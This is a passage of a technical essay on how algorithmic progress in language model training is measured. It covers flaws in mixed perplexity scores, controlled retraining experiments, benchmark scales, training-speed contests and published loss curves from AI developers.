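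But an error can matter without explaining all of the progress. Measurement changes that lowered perplexity by about 5 percent a year would explain half of it, and correcting for them would double the estimated doubling time. A one-time change that lowered every later score by 30 percent would have nearly the same effect, even if no tester changed anything afterward. Comparing 10 percent with the average yearly change in test procedures therefore misses this kind of error, which is the most likely to matter.

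The argument is also partly circular, because the 10 percent estimate comes from the recorded scores and so already includes any drift in them. It would be better to compare the known errors with progress measured on models that one team tested in the same way.

### Comparing models with the same score

Another way to check the regression is to choose a reference model, find later models with about the same perplexity, and see how much less compute they used. A line through those points gives the halving time of the required compute. This needs no scaling exponents, so it avoids dividing by an uncertain β. Ho and colleagues did this for three reference models in the preprint and replaced two of them in the published version.

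| Reference model | Version | Perplexities treated as equal | Width of the range in years of progress | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | Preprint | 17.6–21.3 | 1.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-2 | Preprint | 16.3–18.7 | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| Gopher | Preprint | 6.5–10.2 | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| Megatron-LM | Published | 17.6–21.3 | 1.8 | 11.7 |
| ALiBi | Published | 15.1–21.9 | 3.5 | 16.6 |

(Gopher is a large model that Google DeepMind's predecessor introduced in 2021. The paper gives the ranges as cross-entropy, which converts to these perplexities. For ALiBi it gives 1.18 to 1.34, which makes sense only as base-10 logarithms of perplexity, since the model's perplexity on WikiText-103 is about 18.)

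The preprint's three results differ by a factor of 2.5. The ranges for Megatron-LM and GPT-2 overlap, although one estimate is 14.9 months and the other is 5.9. Each line depends on only a handful of models, so adding or dropping one can change it a lot. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the reference model, and they don't rely on this method.

Errors in units can also distort these comparisons. Suppose a model has a word-level perplexity of 26, but its developers report perplexity per token, at 1.10 tokens per word. The reported figure is 19.3, in the middle of the range for Megatron-LM, so the two models appear to match even though this model's loss per word is 0.30 nats worse. That is 2.8 years of progress, or about a 16-fold difference in compute at a doubling time of 8.4 months. In a comparison of seven models, one such mistake could determine the slope.

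Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by a co-author of the original study, gives an extreme example of how comparing models over a short period can distort the estimated rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly gain continued for a year, training efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million.

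Despite these weaknesses, the published comparisons deserve some weight. Both give slower progress than the preferred equation's upper limit of 11.3 months, though they fall within the wider pooled range of 1.7 to 22.5 months. They cover only 2019 onwards, which excludes the field's first move from words to subwords, but they make it harder to treat 6 months as a settled rate for the later period.

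### A procedure for re-analysis

The formulas give the likely size of a correction, but only a new fit can show how the exponents and year coefficients respond together. The released data and code make this possible. A re-analysis could proceed as follows:

1. **Reproduce the published result.** Run the original code on the original data and check that the median is 6.1 months. Otherwise a later difference could come from the software. Epoch AI reports that Whitfill found a bug in the code, although fixing it didn't change the numbers much.

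2. **Convert the scores.** Put every score on a given corpus in the same unit, starting with the 25 models that Ho and colleagues tested themselves. Where a paper leaves the unit unclear, keep both possible values.

3. **Flag what conversion can't fix.** Label each model for its test conditions and the kind of text it trained on. Record the number of passes over the training data as well.

4. **Exclude scores by fixed rules.** Choose the rules before looking at the new doubling time, and publish the list of excluded models. Exclude only scores that can't be made comparable. Strict exclusion can leave too few models for a usable estimate, as happened when Ho and colleagues removed the transformers.

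5. **Refit the equation after each correction.** Apply the corrections one at a time and then together, and let the exponents change each time. For errors of unknown size, add a term for the label instead of removing the models. Report the change in β along with the doubling time, because a stable doubling time can hide two changes that cancel.

6. **Carry the unclear scores through the resampling.** For each resampled dataset, choose at random between the possible readings of each unclear score. Use the same reading for all scores from one paper, since its authors probably made the same choice each time. The resulting interval then includes uncertainty about units as well as about which models are in the dataset.

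7. **Test whether the checks can detect an error.** Lower all the subword scores by a known amount, such as 10 percent of the loss, and refit. If a check fails to find this artificial error, its failure to find a real one is no evidence that the scores are sound.

8. **Report the range.** Give the median and interval for every reasonable combination of corrections, together with the number of models in each. A single corrected figure would hide how much depends on choices that the papers leave open.

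The seventh step would be the most useful addition to the existing checks because it would show directly how much of a change in units the regression attributes to progress, how much it attributes to larger datasets, and whether the vocabulary term captures any of it.

Nobody appears to have published a re-analysis of this kind. Ho and colleagues did parts of it when they rechecked their data and refitted the equation without the models trained on test text. They don't report converting the scores to one unit or labelling them by unit. Later researchers have mostly run new experiments instead. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained older and newer designs under controlled conditions. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* did the same, using one tokenizer for every model. The historical scores still need correcting, which would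 mostly mean searching 226 papers and their code for the unit and test settings behind each score.

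## Ways of measuring progress that avoid mixed perplexity scores

New experiments can avoid most of the problems with published perplexities because one team can choose the tokenizer, test text and test procedure for every model. Researchers have retrained old methods alongside new ones, scored models on tasks instead of text prediction, and studied contests where all entrants predict the same text. Each approach leaves out some improvements that the historical scores include.

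### Retraining old and new methods

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on web pages from C4 with GPT-2's tokenizer and measured its loss on the same 500,000 validation tokens. Differences in loss between their models therefore can't come from units, vocabulary or the kind of training text. Their paper first appeared in November 2025, but the results below come from the 2026 revision.

One study started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats per token.

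| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Training with the AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 |
| A different learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

These gains don't multiply. Going by the separate results, reverting four components at once should have made a 3.55-fold difference, but the measured difference was 1.33-fold. For the whole change from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, while the measured gain was 7.9. Anyone who multiplies improvements from individual papers will probably overestimate progress.

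The second set of experiments varied the size of the models. Gundlach and colleagues fitted this formula to the best loss each design reached at a given compute C:

L = 1.9 + A / C^α

The 1.9 is the estimated irreducible loss on C4. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for one with older components and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the two transformers improve with compute at nearly the same rate and the LSTM improves more slowly. To match an older-style transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.089/0.067), or about C^1.33. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute roughly doubles its advantage. The measured compute gap between the LSTM and the modern transformer grew from a factor of 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 to a factor of 29 at a loss of 4.4.

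Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a leading model's training budget in 2023. They estimate three gains at that scale:

- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with transformers;
- 3.7-fold from a better balance between model size and data, after Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that developers had been making models too large for their datasets;
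- 2.6-fold from everything else, including a factor of 2 from other papers for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

The product is about 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain could be as low as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would give over a decade.

Retraining also has drawbacks. An old method retrained in a new experiment isn't quite the method people used at the time. Researchers in the 2010s normally trained LSTMs with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network to prevent memorization. Gundlach and colleagues found that a small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without it, so they left it out. That makes sense for web-scale data, but it gives the LSTM a better training setup than most researchers had on Penn Treebank. The experiments also used sequences of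 only 128 tokens, which excludes any gain from longer contexts.

### Reading the gap between 3,360 and 22,000

The total of 3,360 is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated from published scores. Several explanations for the difference are at least as plausible as errors in those scores, which the new experiments avoid.

One is the extrapolation. By the usual formula of 6 × N × D, the largest transformer run in the experiments used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the lines extend over a factor of tens of thousands. Gundlach and colleagues tested what happens if the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents is 25 percent larger or smaller:

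| What stays fixed when the exponent changes | Total gain by 2023 |
|---|---|
| The fitted loss at 10¹⁶ operations | 485 to 35,860 |
| The coefficient A | 17 to 2.16 million |

The first range is more informative, because keeping A fixed also changes the predicted losses at scales with real measurements. Even the first range includes 22,000. The statistical error in the exponents is much smaller than 25 percent of the difference, but it doesn't account for the possibility that someone could tune an LSTM better. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, whereas transformers have had years of study.

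The experiments also leave out improvements that affect the historical scores. Gundlach and colleagues held the training data fixed. They also excluded tokenizers because perplexity depends on the tokenizer, though they could have compared tokenizers using bits per byte, as Limisiewicz and colleagues did. Drawing on other papers, Gundlach and colleagues roughly estimate gains of 1.68-fold from tokenizers and up to 3-fold from data, which would raise the total to about 16,900. The tokenizer figure comes from multilingual training, so it is probably too high for English. With the data estimate alone, the total would be about 10,000.

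Errors in the published scores could account for a similar amount. Correcting the two realistic errors calculated earlier would lengthen the doubling time from 8.4 to 9.8 months, which would reduce the number of doublings from 14.4 to about 12.4 and the gain from 22,000 to around 5,200. Correcting the scores and including the omitted improvements would together more than close the gap, so its size can't be used to estimate either effect.

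Gundlach and colleagues also compare the two totals over 2012 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues calculated the 22,000-fold gain for 2014 to 2023. Nearly all of the reconstructed gain comes from methods introduced in 2017 or later, so starting in 2014 would barely change that total. It would raise the yearly rate from 2.1-fold to about 2.5-fold, compared with 3.0-fold for a 22,000-fold gain over the same nine years.

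### Scoring models on tasks

A single test text is a poor way to compare training datasets because it favors datasets that resemble it. For the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel and Han (2026) therefore measured progress with tasks. They took one published training recipe and one public dataset for each of seven points between 2019 and 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, an imitation of GPT-2's training data, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset with up to 10¹⁹ operations, always using GPT-2's tokenizer and a context of 2,048 tokens. They scored each model on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

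| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0-fold | 1.51-fold |
| Better recipe | 3.7-fold | 1.24-fold |
| Both together | about 15-fold | 1.57-fold |

The total in the last row is calculated from the yearly figure. Multiplying the separate gains from data and recipes gives 44, about three times the measured joint gain. Patel and Han still describe the two as mostly independent, because adding a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88 percent of the variation in scores at one compute budget. But gains in compute multiply only if scores also rise with compute at the same rate for every combination of data and recipe, so the joint gain is the safer figure.

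The ranking of datasets and training recipes can depend on the test. The Pile did worse than OpenWebText on OLMES, which Patel and Han attribute to the Pile's large share of code, patents and scientific papers. OLMES tests knowledge and reasoning in ordinary English, so training on much of that material may not help. At the largest budget, the recipe of GPT-NeoX, an open model from EleutherAI, scored below GPT-2's on OLMES but had a lower loss on held-out web text. Patel and Han suspect noise in the task scores.

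The 12-fold gain from data may also be smaller for large models, which have the capacity to learn from both good and bad text. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² operations in which most historical web datasets were within a factor of three of each other, although its authors claimed a tenfold gain for their own dataset.

#### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

OLMES works for small models, but the best current models would get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join easy and hard benchmarks into one scale. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their equation gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

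score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Researchers can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark if a chain of shared benchmarks connects them.

To estimate algorithmic progress, Ho, Denain and colleagues assumed that capability equals k × ln(training compute) + b. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in one family share a recipe but differ in compute. Then they measured how quickly b rose among the leading models. The compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of e^((yearly rise in b) / k), which is about six for a rise of 0.297 and a k of 0.168.

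This central figure hides a lot of disagreement between the families:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

The published range for the yearly gain, from the lowest limit to the highest, is 1 to 50. A gain of 1 means no progress, and a gain of 50 means a doubling about every two months. As in the perplexity regression, the range is wide because the calculation divides by a small, uncertain exponent. When the researchers estimated k from all models with known compute, the yearly gain fell to 2.7-fold, with an interval of 1.1 to 6.5. They expect this method to underestimate the gain, because better algorithms and more compute tended to arrive together.

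Like mixed perplexity scores, the joined scale combines results measured under different conditions. Epoch AI ran some of the benchmarks itself under consistent conditions, but the other results come from outside sources, which often used different prompts and tools for different models. When a model had several scores on a benchmark, Ho, Denain and colleagues used the highest.

Task scores have the advantage of reflecting training done after pretraining, the initial text-prediction stage. Developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a reward signal strengthens what works. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its joined scale rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI connects this to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which write out intermediate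 steps before answering. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four capability measures show a similar acceleration. Perplexity on a fixed text would not show most of this acceleration. However, reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question, and a measure based on training compute attributes the gains from that extra compute to better algorithms.

#### Contamination and tuning to benchmarks

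Contamination raises a task score only if the answers leak along with the questions. A small increase in score can then look like a large increase in training compute. Suppose a leak raises a model's score from 50 to 55 percent on benchmarks with a slope of 1. Its estimated capability rises by 0.20, which is equivalent to 3.3 times as much training compute if k is 0.168. The effect would be smaller if only a few of the model's benchmarks leaked.

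Leaks probably affect newer models more than older ones, because the questions in a public benchmark spread across the web over time and newer models train on newer text. This difference would distort a trend, whereas leaks that affected old and new models equally would mostly cancel out. Adding fresh benchmarks to the joined scale limits the problem but doesn't remove it. Patel and Han don't mention checking whether OLMES questions occur in their seven datasets.

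Tuning to benchmarks is harder to call an error. Some of the newer datasets in Patel and Han's comparison use classifiers to choose text that improves a model's performance. If the classifiers favour text that resembles school exams, scores on exam-like tests rise, and the model really is better at them. But the compute gain measured on those tests may be much smaller for other work. Ho, Denain and colleagues found signs of such specialization. Claude models scored higher than the joined scale predicted on a programming benchmark and lower on one with images, while Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern.

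### Contests with fixed validation text

Contests still use loss, but everyone must predict the same text under the same rules. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants race to train a small model on eight H100 processors to a loss of 3.28 nats per token on a fixed sample of FineWeb, a public collection of web text. The model can use at most about 124 million parameters for each token, the size of the smallest GPT-2.

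| Date | Time to reach the target |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 (starting point) | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | 3 minutes |
| About October 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds |
| June 2026 | 77.3 seconds |

The first three times come from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the fourth from djdumpling's *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), and the last from a social media post by Yiping Wang (2026).

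The total improvement is 35-fold, but the yearly rate depends on the start date. Counting from the start of the contest gives about sixfold a year. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a post by a co-author of the Gundlach paper, instead counts from 2019, because the starting model follows GPT-2's design, and gets 1.61-fold a year. Counting from the start of the contest treats older inventions as progress made during it. Rotary position encoding, for example, was already in wide use by 2024. Counting from 2019 means assuming that the starting model was no better than GPT-2 was that year. The earlier date makes more sense for measuring progress in the field as a whole.

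Better software can run the same operations faster, so a shorter time on fixed hardware doesn't necessarily mean less compute. The post used AI tools to estimate the operations behind each record and found that faster software contributed a factor of only about 1.1. The starting code was already well optimized in 2024, so software may have mattered more before then.

The rate of 1.61 is also close to the 1.58 that the post derives from the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues for models of about 10¹⁸ operations. The agreement is partly luck, since for 2019 to 2023, the years both cover, the speedrun rate implies a 6.8-fold gain and the experiments imply only a 2.9-fold gain.

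When a contest has a single target, entrants can tune their methods to that target. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that AI agents made about 10,000 runs on a version of the contest that allows changes mainly to the optimizer and its settings. They cut the record from 2,990 training steps to 2,930, or 2 percent. After so many runs, some of the gain may come from settings that suit one model size and one validation sample. Keller Jordan, the speedrun's founder, has said that some of its tricks are unlikely to work at larger scales. The post found similar but slightly smaller gains for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so most of the improvements seem to carry over to at least that size.

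Because the dataset is fixed, the measured gain excludes progress in data. According to the post, better data and better use of it would raise the total gain about tenfold and the yearly rate to around 2.2-fold, but this estimate relies on uncertain details of how OpenAI trained GPT-2.

#### Parameter Golf

Parameter Golf fixed the training time instead of the target loss. The score fell from 1.2244 bits per byte for the organisers' baseline to 1.058, a reduction of about 14 percent. Measuring in bits per byte let participants change the tokenizer, which would have made a per-token target unfair. Changing the tokenizer also made it possible for faulty byte counts to make the Scylla entries look like a record.

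This score can't be converted directly into compute. Every entry had the same ten minutes to train, so finding out how much longer the baseline needs to reach 1.058 would require training it for longer. It might never get there within the 16-megabyte limit. Some of the gains also came from storing the weights in fewer bits, which matters a great deal under that limit and much less without it.

The testing method varied between entries, although the validation text was fixed. OpenAI accepted entries that kept training during the test, as long as they scored each passage before learning from it. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the kind of test-time adaptation that a historical dataset should exclude. According to the documentation on Mintlify, a new record had to improve on the old one by at least 0.005 nats. That rule excludes small chance differences, but it doesn't prevent gradual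 tuning to the validation text over more than 2,000 submissions.

A contest like this can show which ideas help under its rules. But a yearly rate of progress calculated from its two months would mean very little, because participants were competing for attention and free compute and could copy each other's code within hours.

### The loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic

Perplexity has recently returned as a measure of the most advanced models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's own results and proposed that AI developers use perplexity to compare models and to agree on limits for future training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses these results, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5 on one held-out set of text from OpenAI's codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022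 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

Testing every model on one private text is a much better basis for a trend than scores from hundreds of papers, but it doesn't allow comparisons between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's tokenizer uses more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers its models' perplexity per token. Measuring bits per byte on a shared text would correct for the tokenizer difference.

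In December, Anthropic responded with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which shows the company's loss curve beside an index of task performance, an internal version of Epoch AI's scale that joins multiple benchmarks. The loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude model in 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

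Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone as a limit, partly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. The following figures for OpenAI's models come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese report on the article:

| Model | Pretraining loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's task index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
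| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four models but scores 12 points below o3 on tasks. Three successive Claude models also differ in task performance despite having the same loss of 0.279, with index scores of 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Kaplan therefore proposes keeping loss as an early warning and combining it with task scores and other tests after training.

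The index is flawed as a comparison between companies because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal settings and OpenAI's in their public ones, according to 机器之心. Neither company's curve isolates algorithmic progress, because the fall in loss also includes the effect of more compute. Separating the two would require knowing each model's training compute as well as its loss.

### Choosing a measure

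| Question | Suitable measure | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| How much less compute does it take to predict a text as well as before? | Historical scores in one unit, with labels for test conditions and training data | 2.7- to 3.9-fold a year |
| How much have network designs and training methods improved? | Retraining with one tokenizer and one dataset, at several scales | 1.6-fold a year at 10¹⁸ operations, 2.1-fold along the path of leading models |
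| What is a better tokenizer worth? | Retraining with several tokenizers, scored in bits per byte on one text | 6- to 8-fold in total for byte-pair tokens over characters |
| What is better training data worth? | One recipe with several datasets, scored on varied tasks | 1.5-fold a year |
| How much less training compute does a given level of task performance require? | A joined benchmark scale with each model's training compute | 6-fold a year, range 1 to 50 |
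| How much can people improve the training of one small model? | A contest with a fixed loss target | 35-fold in total |
| Is one developer's pretraining speeding up? | Loss per byte on one private text | Seven times faster since February 2026, for OpenAI |
| How capable is a finished model? | Varied, recent task benchmarks with the same settings for every model | No rate in compute |

These rates measure different improvements, so averaging them would be a mistake, as would treating the spread between them as uncertainty about one true value. A better web page filter raises the gain that Patel and Han measure, but the speedrun excludes it because its data is fixed. A better reinforcement learning method raises scores on the joined benchmark scale but leaves pretraining loss unchanged. A better tokenizer can affect the historical scores, but the retraining experiments use the same tokenizer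 for every model.

The rate of progress also depends on which model is the starting point, even with perfect measurements. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, because the transformer's advantage increases with scale, but the same models remain twice as efficient as ordinary transformers throughout, which shows no growth.

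For the same reason, a small laboratory and a leading developer need different estimates of progress. The retraining experiments imply annual progress of 1.6-fold for a laboratory whose compute budget stays at 10¹⁸ operations and 2.1-fold for a developer whose budget grows with the largest models. Over five years, these rates compound to about 10-fold and 41-fold, respectively.
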